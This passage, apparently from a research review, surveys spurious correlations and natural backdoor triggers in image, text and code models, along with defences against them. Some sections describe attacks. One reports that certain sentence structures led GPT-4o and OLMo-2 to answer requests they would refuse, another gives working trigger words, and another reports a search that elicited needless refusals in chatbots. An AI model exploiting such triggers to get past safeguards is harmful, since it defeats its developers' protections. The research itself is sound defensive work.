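| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | −4.4 points | +0.01 points | +12 points |
| ViT-H/14, pretrained on 3.6 billion pictures | 88.5% | −3.1 points | +0.35 points | +18 points |
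| Average of all models tested | 78.6% | −10.7 points | +1.74 points | +26.7 points |

The watermark helped every model recognize real cartons, but it was a poor trigger for the answer "carton" on other pictures. Even in ResNet-50, it raised the average probability of that answer only from 0.07% to about 7.6%. It would work much better for someone who only wanted the network to be wrong, since it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

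Some of those errors probably occur because the watermark covers part of the picture. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, offer evidence of another reason, that watermarks affect classes other than "carton". They stamped random strings of seven characters onto 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how well each output of 20 networks separated stamped pictures from clean ones. Chinese characters strongly affected the outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", among others. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to them. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits had weaker effects, mainly on classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text belongs in the picture. A Chinese watermark may therefore spread probability over many wrong classes instead of concentrating it on one.

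The sensitivity can also carry over to new tasks. Many developers keep the internal features of an ImageNet network and train only a new final layer on their own data. Bykov and colleagues did this with a different set of photographs and found that the new outputs also responded to Chinese characters. Discarding the most sensitive 0.5% of the features greatly reduced the problem, and discarding up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

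### X-rays from more than one source

Medical datasets often combine images from several hospitals. If one hospital has more sick patients than another, any mark that identifies the hospital also predicts the disease. Bykov and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which networks for detecting pneumonia picked up patient information in the X-ray images. Li and colleagues cite similar work on COVID-19, in which diagnosis models performed much worse after researchers removed cues such as hospital tags.

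Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, recreated the early stage of a pandemic, when few images of the new disease exist. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, all without COVID-19, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, of which 342 were positive. Every positive image therefore came from GitHub, and 62% of the GitHub images in the training set were positive.

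A classifier trained on the features of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions, reached 88.6% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative images. It classified all 45 older negative images correctly but gave false alarms on 10 of the 25 negative images from GitHub, a rate of 40% compared with 14% across all negative images. A hospital using the system would see varied images like those from GitHub, so the overall score was misleading.

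Because heatmaps for single images would not show why PubMedCLIP represents two X-rays as similar, the team used a variant that assigns the similarity score to pairs of regions, one from each image. In the pairs of positive X-rays they show, the similarity came from text-like annotations in both images. The team did not paste such text onto a negative X-ray to test whether it would act as a trigger and change the answer. The false alarms suggest that it might sometimes work, but they could also have come from other features that GitHub's images share.

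### Cues that come from the training method

PubMedCLIP learned its features before anyone gave it COVID-19 labels, so its reliance on text couldn't have come from the correlation between source and diagnosis. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (journal version, 2025), Kauffmann and colleagues argue that in *unsupervised* models, which learn without labels for a particular task, such cues come less from the data than from the training method.

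CLIP's features for garbage trucks responded to a logo in the corner of the picture, while those of SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching two altered crops of the same picture, responded to the truck. This makes sense because CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and text in a picture often helps with that. In a task with eight kinds of truck, adding a logo to every test picture lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%, but hardly changed the accuracy of classifiers built on the other two.

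In pictures of fish, the features learned by SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to people and hardly at all to the fish. Anglers often hold up their catch, and a person in the middle of a picture is easy to match across two crops. On test pictures that all contained people, with the classes rebalanced, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. A network trained on labels from the start lost only two points.

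A cue doesn't have to be a recognizable object. One simple system for factory inspection compares the pixels of a product photograph with those of flawless examples and flags anything too different. Kauffmann and colleagues found that it relied partly on fine-grained noise in the background. When they replaced the crude method for shrinking the photographs with a better one that smooths away such noise, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

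In these cases, the earlier training may largely determine which cue a classifier uses, before it learns the labels, because a classifier built on existing features can only use what those features represent. A developer can therefore fix several later tasks at once by correcting the shared features. After Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on trucks with logos went back up to 85.0%.

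Models of this type are still sensitive to text. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that watermarks with the name of a wrong class lower the accuracy of classifiers built on CLIP and on SigLIP, a similar model, but have no effect on those built on DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. The benchmark trains its classifiers on pictures stamped with the right class name to make the classifiers more sensitive to text. It therefore measures how easily a classifier can pick up text from these features rather than how often it does so by accident.

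### Birds on the wrong background

A natural dataset rarely contains enough exceptions to measure how much a network relies on a cue. To get around this, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared against an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest. The researchers chose this correlation, so the background is not strictly an unplanted cue, but it imitates a kind that occurs in ordinary photographs.

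A ResNet-50 reached 97.3% average accuracy when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted as in the training set, but only 60.0% on its worst combination. Changing the background could thus cause errors fairly often, but far less reliably than a planted trigger.

The 4,795 training pictures included 56 waterbirds on land. These are distinguishing examples, because the rule "water means waterbird" gets them wrong. The network classified every training picture correctly but still did badly on new pictures of the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate. It had apparently memorized many of the exceptions while continuing to rely on the background. When the team stopped training after one pass through the data, accuracy on that combination was only 6.7%, so at that stage the background determined nearly every answer there.

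Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing what training minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, to which 56 pictures contribute very little. Their method, *group distributionally robust optimization*, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g E_{(x,y)∼P_g} [ ℓ(θ; (x, y)) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters and P_g for the distribution of group g. If the network can memorize everything, the loss on every training group goes to zero and the new objective adds little. The team therefore combined it with a strong penalty on large parameters, which made memorization harder. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 84.6%, while ordinary training with the same penalty managed only 21.3%. The method needs somebody to identify the spurious feature beforehand and label every training picture for it.

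Some caution is needed with the exact scores because Waterbirds has a known labelling error. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds, so some answers counted as mistakes may be correct.

Sagawa and colleagues found a larger gap in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs they did not alter. The model had to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender was 41.1%.

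### Guessing the answer from half the question

Text datasets have accidental cues too, and the clearest examples come from *natural language inference*. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and has to decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). Nobody should be able to do this reliably without reading the premise.

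Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a large dataset for this task. For each photo caption they were shown, they wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the test labels right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, against about 35% for the most common label.

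To find out which words gave the labels away, the team computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ].

This is positive if the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. The results reflect the workers' habits. To write something that had to be true, workers replaced specific words with general ones, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" indicate entailment. For neutral sentences, they added plausible details or a purpose, which produced words such as "tall", "sad" and "because". For contradictions, they used "nobody" and "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also indicates contradiction, probably because so many captions were about dogs.

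The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors." The sample neutral sentence added a purpose, to catch a stick.

Length was another clue. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. But individual clues were weak, so the classifier needed to combine many. In SNLI, none of the five words most typical of contradictions appeared in more than 3.2% of them.

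The 67% describes the dataset, and a model that reads both sentences need not use these clues. To test whether such models do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three of the best models of the time, all of which read both sentences. The strongest scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap is good evidence of reliance on the clues, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. But 72.7% is far above chance, so the models had learned something about how the sentences relate.

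*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) deleted one word at a time from the input of a model trained on full SNLI pairs to measure each word's importance. The telltale words often ranked as the most important when the score was based on similar training examples. They ranked lower, sometimes only fifth or sixth, when it was based on the model's own confidence.

Negation words are hard to use as a trigger without changing the meaning of the sentence. Inserting "nobody" into a hypothesis usually turns it into a different claim, for which "contradiction" may be the right answer. Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". BERT, a language model then widely used for such tasks, scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. This puts a rough limit on the strength of the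 cue, since BERT usually gave the right answer even where the cue lowered accuracy most.

Other inference datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a finding by Poliak and colleagues that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. The problem also persists when language models write the hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own test sentences but 88% on sentences written by GPT-4. GPT-4 had apparently reproduced the workers' habits more consistently than the workers themselves.

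### Word overlap

Gururangan and colleagues also noticed that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consisted entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked whether models had turned such a correlation into a rule. They considered three versions, each a special case of the one before:

- *lexical overlap*: a premise entails any sentence made up of its words;
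- *subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words;
- *constituent*: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it.

All three rules often work. "The lawyer was advised by the actor" does entail "The actor advised the lawyer." But "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", even though the words are the same.

Of MultiNLI's 392,702 examples, 2,158 support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could keep the overlap rule and learn a separate one for negation.

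McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 test pairs, called HANS. The rules give the right answer for only half of the pairs. They tested BERT and three earlier models, all trained on MultiNLI. The models were nearly always right where the rules worked. Where the rules failed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs where the only change was swapping the subject and object.

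People also find some of these sentences difficult. Online workers scored 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so they were not following the rules. Language experts scored 97%.

Word overlap is a very strong trigger. With only two possible answers, accuracy below 10% means that the models answered "entailment" more than 90% of the time when that answer was wrong. An attacker who wanted that answer could get it by building a false hypothesis from the words of the premise. But overlap is a relation between two sentences, so the attacker has to rewrite the hypothesis instead of just adding a fixed pattern such as a sticker.

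BERT probably failed despite being able to represent the relevant grammar. Other work had shown that it did well on tasks that require telling subjects from objects, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that the examples in MultiNLI did not make clear how that information bears on inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT and most of the other models did very well on HANS. The improvement partly carried over to sentence types left out of the added data. But when the only passive examples in the added data were incorrect inferences, BERT scored 0% on correct inferences from passive sentences, so it may have learned a new shortcut, that passive premises never entail anything.

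These scores are for models from 2019 and earlier and are not evidence that current language models fail in the same way. Different training data largely removed the problem, which is a reason to expect current models, with their far larger training sets, to do better on such sentences.

### Formats and phrasings that change a chatbot's behaviour

Larger training sets bring their own accidental correlations. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib et al., 2025) examined links between a sentence's subject area and its *syntactic template*, the sequence of its nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. If nearly all the geography questions in a training set follow one template, a model may treat any sentence with that template as a geography question, even if its words mean something else.

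Such a correlation, created in an artificial dataset, lowered the performance of OLMo-2 models on questions about people, places and other entities. The effect also appeared in OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o in a test on existing models and ordinary instruction data. Attackers could exploit it, because some sentence structures led OLMo-2-7B Instruct and GPT-4o to answer requests they would otherwise have refused.

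*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traces a broader set of failures to *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a language model into an assistant. Post-training combines many datasets ("chunks"), each meant to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or correcting false claims. Each chunk also has its own style. If a dataset of programming tasks happens to use formal language, a model may learn to respond to formal language with code. In these cases developers often haven't fully specified the intended rule, because the data shows a behaviour without showing when the model shouldn't use it.

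The team traced several such cases in Tülu 3, whose developers published all its training data. Their tool describes the unwanted part of a response in words and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses. It then counts the features that the corresponding prompts share.

- *Formal vocabulary.* Tülu 3 sometimes answered questions about language with code if they contained words like "elucidate". That word appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one programming dataset.
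- *Mathematical typesetting.* In one mathematics dataset, 23% of prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the answers used a Python package called sympy. Tülu 3 cannot run Python. When the team added LaTeX markup to other mathematics problems without changing their meaning, it used sympy 50% more often and invented the results, so its accuracy fell.
- *Headings.* Some training tasks had headings such as "Context:" and asked for very short answers. Adding this style to 1,500 logic questions shortened Tülu 3's answers by 70% on average and lowered its accuracy by 14%. A different model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed.

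About 250 examples in Tülu 3's training data corrected false claims about inventions, for instance by answering "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" with a statement that he did not. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test whether the examples caused this error, Murray and colleagues trained new models on different mixtures of data. Either removing the false questions or adding true ones with correct answers reduced the error, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

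The question format was a chosen cue, because a model that knew who invented what could have fitted the same examples without it. Tülu 3 also often ended answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct." Over 100,000 training examples follow this pattern, and the phrase appears in 93% of the answers to prompts with the two-part numbering. Nothing in the mathematics calls for the phrase, so a general rule that fits these answers has to use the numbering. The numbering is therefore a forced cue, like a planted trigger, even though nobody intended to attack the model.

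Because the training data of commercial models is secret, Murray and colleagues could only look for the behaviour. They described a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model then wrote prompts with random combinations of features, another model scored the responses, and the search favoured features from high-scoring prompts. It found failures in all the models tested, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. In the search for needless refusals, all 75 final prompts produced them in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in GPT-5.1, but only 1% did in Claude Opus 4.5. The search was designed to find failures, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary users would meet one.

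Some of the prompts are ordinary questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials. When it made this error on questions of this kind, it often stated the correct sum in the same reply. It also answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The team found no clear pattern in the wordings that caused the error. Anyone could use one of these wordings as a trigger, but they would gain little from it.

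Newer models have since replaced these, but results from Tülu 3 suggest that size alone won't remove such cues. Its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions all learned them from the same data, and the smallest was affected most consistently. Later rounds of reinforcement learning strengthened some of the habits and weakened others, in no pattern the team could predict. Adding Anthropic's published instructions for Claude to the prompt greatly reduced the failures in the Claude models but did not eliminate them.

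### Fixing one cue at a time

Adding counterexamples worked well for HANS and the invention questions. Deleting the examples that contain a cue is riskier. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every SNLI contradiction that contains the word "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, making it a clue to those labels instead.

A fix that reduces a model's reliance on one cue can also increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues studied this with pictures of city and country cars, each pasted onto a background next to a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each independently matched the type of car 95% of the time, so both were misleading in only 0.25% of the training pictures. Many methods that made a network rely less on one of the two cues made it rely more on the other. The same happened with watermarks, textures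 and backgrounds in ImageNet.

All these repairs require someone to know what the cue is. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Lin and colleagues that explains why. Two causal accounts can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature will keep predicting the label when conditions change. In general, developers can't tell the two accounts apart by analyzing the training data alone, so they need outside information, such as labels for the suspected cue or edited examples in which only the cue has changed.

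## Backdoors found in models trained on clean data

People found the watermark on cartons and the telltale words in SNLI by noticing a pattern in the data and then testing it on a model. Tao, Wang and colleagues started from the model instead. For *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), they downloaded 56 ordinarily trained models and searched them for inputs that worked like triggers, without knowing of any flaw in the training data. Forty of the models classified pictures, 14 classified text and two analysed compiled programs. The team used 20 kinds of planted backdoor from the security literature as a guide to what a trigger might look like.

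### A definition that leaves out the attacker

Tao and colleagues define a *backdoor vulnerability* without reference to how it arose. A model f has one if somebody can find a fixed transformation g, the trigger, such that:

- f is accurate on ordinary inputs;
- f outputs a chosen wrong label y_t for most of the transformed inputs g(x);
- people classify g(x) just as they classify x.

A visible sticker on a stop sign meets the last condition because people still read the sign correctly. Nobody can compute how people would classify thousands of altered pictures, so the team replaced this condition with a limit β on the size of the change. They measured size differently for different kinds of trigger, for instance by counting altered pixels or comparing the style of two pictures. A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart.

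For the simplest kind, a patch, the transformation is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ.

Here x is the original picture, δ is a pattern, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. A mask of 0.2 everywhere lays a faint copy of the pattern over the whole picture.

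An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses m and δ first and then trains the model to respond to them. Tao and colleagues kept the model fixed and adjusted m and δ to minimize

E[ℓ(f(x′), y_t)] + λk · (size / β)^b.

The first term shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the chosen label. The second, with b greater than 1, grows steeply as the trigger gets too big. For most kinds of trigger, the search needed only 100 sample pictures for a CIFAR-10 model and 300 for an ImageNet model.

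### What the search found

The search found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. In VGG16, a standard image network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels (0.9% of the picture) produced the same wrong answer on 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For comparison, the team show a planted patch that covers 4.6% of the picture.

Success varied a lot between kinds of trigger. The table gives some of the results for 20 CIFAR-10 models, using the most successful target class in each. Random guessing would give 10%.

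| Planted attack that served as the model | What the trigger does | Average success of natural counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Covers a small, fixed area | 88.3% |
| Dynamic | Covers a small area that depends on the picture | 83.6% |
| Composite | Replaces half the picture with material from another class | 99.95% |
| Invisible | Changes the whole picture faintly | 95.5% |
| Filter | Changes the colours, like a photo filter | 68.0% |
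| WaNet | Warps the picture slightly | 31.5% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that WaNet has no natural counterpart, since such warping doesn't occur in the real world. The composite result is close to 100% for a less interesting reason: "aeroplane" is a reasonable answer when half the picture shows parts of an aeroplane, and people's reading of the picture would probably change too.

Three existing scanners for planted backdoors found 24, 53 and 65 natural ones in the same models. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because those scanners look only for patches. The total of 315 depends on how many target classes the team tried, so it isn't a count of all the triggers in these models.

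Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a sentiment model's answer from positive to negative in 90% of test cases. Changing its answer from negative to positive took three words, "compelling refreshing refreshing". These are words of praise, so a model that responds to them has learned something relevant to the task, whereas "tomatoes" is much more like a spurious feature.

### Same data, same triggers

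To find out where the triggers come from, Tao and colleagues built four of them using three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five other networks with different architectures. Most worked on more than 70% of the test pictures. One did worse on three of the networks, but still changed the answer on about half the pictures. When the team retrained a network with other settings, such as a different batch size or learning rate, the triggers usually lost some strength but kept working. They conclude that the triggers come mainly from the dataset.

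That conclusion is plausible, but all the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the experiment had no control network trained on different pictures of the same ten classes. The triggers might have worked on such a network too, in which case the peculiarities of CIFAR-10 would not explain them. Architecture also mattered more than the conclusion suggests. Most triggers built on two VGG networks worked well on other VGG networks but much less well on other architectures.

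*Securing Code Understanding* comes closer to making the missing comparison. It searched for natural triggers among variable and function names in code. Triggers transferred better between different architectures fine-tuned on the same data than between two copies of one architecture fine-tuned separately on Python and Java. This supports the emphasis on data, although switching programming languages changes far more than a few incidental correlations.

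### Are these just universal perturbations?

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to make a model answer wrongly. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single, almost invisible perturbation can make a network misclassify most natural images. The paper linked this to the geometry of the boundaries between a network's classes, not to cues in the training data. A sceptic can therefore say that Tao and colleagues rediscovered an old weakness. In the packing shed, a search of the clean camera network might return a strip of blue plastic, which would show that the network had learned a shortcut. It might instead return a speckled pattern that was never in any photograph, which would not show this.

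The transfer results don't resolve this objection, because universal perturbations also transfer between networks. Tao and colleagues instead point to differences in form. They describe a universal perturbation as a change to only the raw input that must be imperceptible and has no particular target label, whereas their triggers can be visible patches or changes of style and target a chosen label.

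This distinction is weak for patches. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines universal perturbations with a chosen target and notes that they can be small patches. The VGG16 patch fits both descriptions. More importantly, you can't tell from a trigger's form where the model's response to it came from.

*Securing Code Understanding* uses a better criterion, distinguishing natural triggers from universal perturbations by their origin. By this criterion, a natural trigger is a feature of the training data that the model learned to associate with a label, whereas a universal perturbation need not correspond to anything in the data. Applying the criterion requires showing that a given trigger came from the training data. Tao and colleagues only suspect that their image models share "low-level spurious features", and they don't trace the VGG16 patch to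 anything in ImageNet.

The two categories also overlap, because universal perturbations carry some meaning themselves. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), Park, Wei and colleagues magnified some perturbations and saw shapes resembling the target class, such as dogs' heads and birds. The parts that looked most like the target also had the most effect on the network. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) also concludes that universal perturbations contain features of their own, and that the original image acts like noise by comparison.

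Park and colleagues then measured how much a network could learn from these features. They gave each training picture a random target class, added a perturbation for that class and changed the label to match, so that only the perturbation predicted the label. A new network trained on these pictures classified 23.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. With perturbations computed separately for each picture, the figure was 74.5%. Universal perturbations therefore contain a little information that distinguishes the classes in ordinary pictures.

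These perturbations were faint changes to the whole image, so the results may not hold for patches. If they do hold, the VGG16 patch may well exploit something the network learned from its data. But a fragment that looks like a bird is part of a core feature, like the deer antlers that Khaddaj and colleagues discuss, so the patch isn't necessarily a shortcut.

### Words can be counted

The case is stronger for text, because words recur exactly and anyone can count how often each appears with each label. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes its triggers as a form of universal perturbation, but reports that many matched known biases in the data. In a model trained on SNLI, putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis changed the answer to "contradiction" for 99.43% of entailed examples. "Sad", which is typical of neutral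 hypotheses, cut accuracy on entailed examples to 1.5% or less in three models, including one the team had not used to search for triggers.

But both words can change the meaning of the hypothesis. Other triggers don't change the meaning of the input but have no known source. "Zoning tapping fiennes" lowered a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and Wallace and colleagues do not trace it to any bias in the reviews. "Tomatoes" might avoid both problems, since it doesn't alter a reviewer's opinion and could plausibly come from mentions of the review site Rotten Tomatoes. But Tao and colleagues do not report how often it appears in negative training reviews.

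*Securing Code Understanding* measured how strongly each name was associated with the target, and called a name biased if its association was more than three standard deviations above the average. In the model CodeBERT, every trigger checked for code search and code summarization contained at least one biased name.

Removing the biased name weakened a trigger much more than removing any other name. For example, adding "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" to a piece of code placed it, on average, 31% of the way down the results of searches containing "file", compared with 41% when "filename" was left out of the trigger. But biased names on their own worked only slightly better than random ones, so the triggers also needed the right combination of names.

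This is good evidence that a correlation in the training data contributes to the trigger. It is weaker evidence that the correlation is spurious, because code with a variable called "filename" probably does have something to do with files. The clearest model error in the study came from a different task, defect detection. Renaming a variable "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made CodeBERT classify a defective program as defect-free. The new name is irrelevant to the defect, but "Choice" never appears in the dataset, and the study doesn't link the other parts of the name to either label.

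So the objection fails for some text triggers, which clearly rely on learned correlations, but it hasn't been answered for most image triggers or for many of the stranger strings of words.

### Detectors that do not carry over

Many detectors made for planted triggers work poorly on natural ones, which suggests that the two kinds of trigger work differently inside a model. STRIP, for example, lays other pictures over a suspicious input and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, as it usually does with a planted trigger. When tested on natural patches that worked on all classes, it missed at least 20% of the triggered pictures in 17 of 20 ImageNet models. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate, did little against most natural triggers. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the triggers exploiting features the model also uses for ordinary pictures.

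Measurements inside CodeBERT fit this explanation. In *Securing Code Understanding*, planted triggers moved the model's internal representation of a program by an average distance of 7.8 in the last layer, and the altered programs formed a separate cluster. Natural triggers moved it by 2.8, and the altered programs stayed mixed with clean ones. But the planted triggers also succeeded almost every time, while the natural ones were much less reliable, so some of the difference may reflect how strong the triggers were.

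The trigger's appearance also matters. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) used "natural" in another sense, for everyday objects that already appear together in photographs. They represented two image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, as networks that link objects by the number of pictures they share. An object with many strong links, such as jeans, a doormat or a chain-link fence, is a candidate trigger. The team then chose classes that often appear with the trigger but seldom with one another, because too much overlap would make training harder.

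Wenger and colleagues made jeans a trigger by taking genuine photographs that included jeans and changing their labels to a target class. The backdoor comes from the relabeling, so this is a dirty-label attack that uses an ordinary object instead of a sticker as the trigger. Models trained on Open Images data relabeled in this way classified 72% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 79% without the attack, and gave the target label for 68% of pictures with the trigger.

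Four standard defences failed. STRIP caught 4% of the poisoned pictures. The most successful defence caught 65%, but removing those pictures and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average. Detectors can therefore miss a deliberately planted trigger when it is an ordinary object. Their failure on clean models may only show that they rely on the oddness of the usual planted patterns. It does not prove that natural triggers work by a different mechanism.

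### Repairs that do

Searching for a trigger and then training the model to ignore it works on both planted and natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on patches generated during training. A new search then found patches with a success rate of 27%, down from 95%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. Composite triggers still worked every time. *Isolate Trigger* (2025), a tool designed for planted backdoors, found triggers with success rates of 74% to 90% in clean models for digits, traffic signs and faces, and reduced these rates to below 0.3%. In *Securing Code Understanding*, a similar repair was the only one of five defences that worked fairly consistently, though the test reused the triggers already found instead of searching for new ones.

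These successes are useful to a defender but are weak evidence of a shared origin. The method works with any fixed change to the input that alters the model's answers, including a universal perturbation with no source in the data.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, took a tool in the other direction. Researchers had used z-scores to find annotation artifacts, and He and colleagues used them to find poisoned text. For a feature a, such as a word, and a label y, the score is

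z = (p̂(y|a) − p(y)) / √(p(y)(1 − p(y)) / n),

where p̂(y|a) is the share of examples with the feature that have the label, p(y) is the label's share of the whole dataset, and n is the number of examples with the feature. Suppose half of all reviews are negative. A word that occurs in 400 reviews, 220 of them negative, scores (0.55 − 0.5)/0.025 = 2. If 398 of the 400 are negative, it scores 19.8.

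The team deleted every training example with an extreme feature, meaning one whose score was at least 18 standard deviations from the average. They tested this on four datasets in which 20% of the examples were poisoned. When the trigger consisted of inserted rare words, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to within 0.2 percentage points of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

The filter was less reliable when the attacker rephrased whole sentences to follow a rare grammatical template. On a dataset of news stories, it removed about 93% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time because the few that remained were enough. The filter also discarded between 3.5% and 38% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset and attack, because some harmless features also had extreme scores.

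He and colleagues show how much a planted word stands out among the correlations in a dataset. But the filter doesn't examine a model, so its success can't show that a network learns or stores planted and natural cues in the same way.

A repair inside the network is more informative. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, treat a layer's weights W as a memory that turns input features k into output features v = Wk. They take a picture with the cue and the same picture without it. A small change to W then makes the features k* of the first produce the output v* of the second:

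W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

The method computes the vector Λ, and C summarizes the features of other pictures so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible. The best layer to edit varies, so the method first estimates which layer contributes most to the fault.

With 20 such pairs, the edit reduced a planted trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 0.3% and barely changed overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues also added a pattern to correctly labelled pictures of one class, which made the network more accurate on pictures with the pattern than on pictures without it. The edit narrowed this gap from 5.6 points to 0.1.

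One experiment tested a cue that the researchers had not added. In a collection of skin photographs, some harmless growths have coloured patches beside them. A network correctly classified 87.5% of pictures with patches but only 61.5% of those without. The researchers then edited the network using ten pictures in which they had replaced the patches with clear skin. After the edit, it correctly classified 62.5% of pictures with patches and 61% of those without.

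In both cases, a small change to the weights can largely break the link between cue and answer. This suggests the links are similar in form, though the method would probably work on many other known differences between two pictures. The method also requires someone to have already identified the cue.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 20 cleaned examples cut the planted trigger's success on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 13%, but the gap due to the spurious pattern grew from 5.6 to 10.7 points. A likely reason is that the planted trigger caused wrong answers, which further training could correct, while the spurious pattern accompanied right answers and so left little error to correct.

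## Whether one simplicity bias explains both

A common explanation for both planted triggers and natural shortcuts is that neural networks tend to rely on simple cues, and a sticker or a watermark is simpler than the object in the picture. This explanation is circular if "simple" only means "whatever the network learned", so researchers have looked for definitions of simplicity that they can check independently.

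### Boundaries with few straight pieces

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if a classifier using only that feature needs a boundary with fewer straight pieces. In the packing shed, yellowness is as simple as possible if one cut-off separates ripe from unripe fruit. A feature along which ripe and unripe fruit alternated in five bands would be less simple, because a classifier would need four cut-offs.

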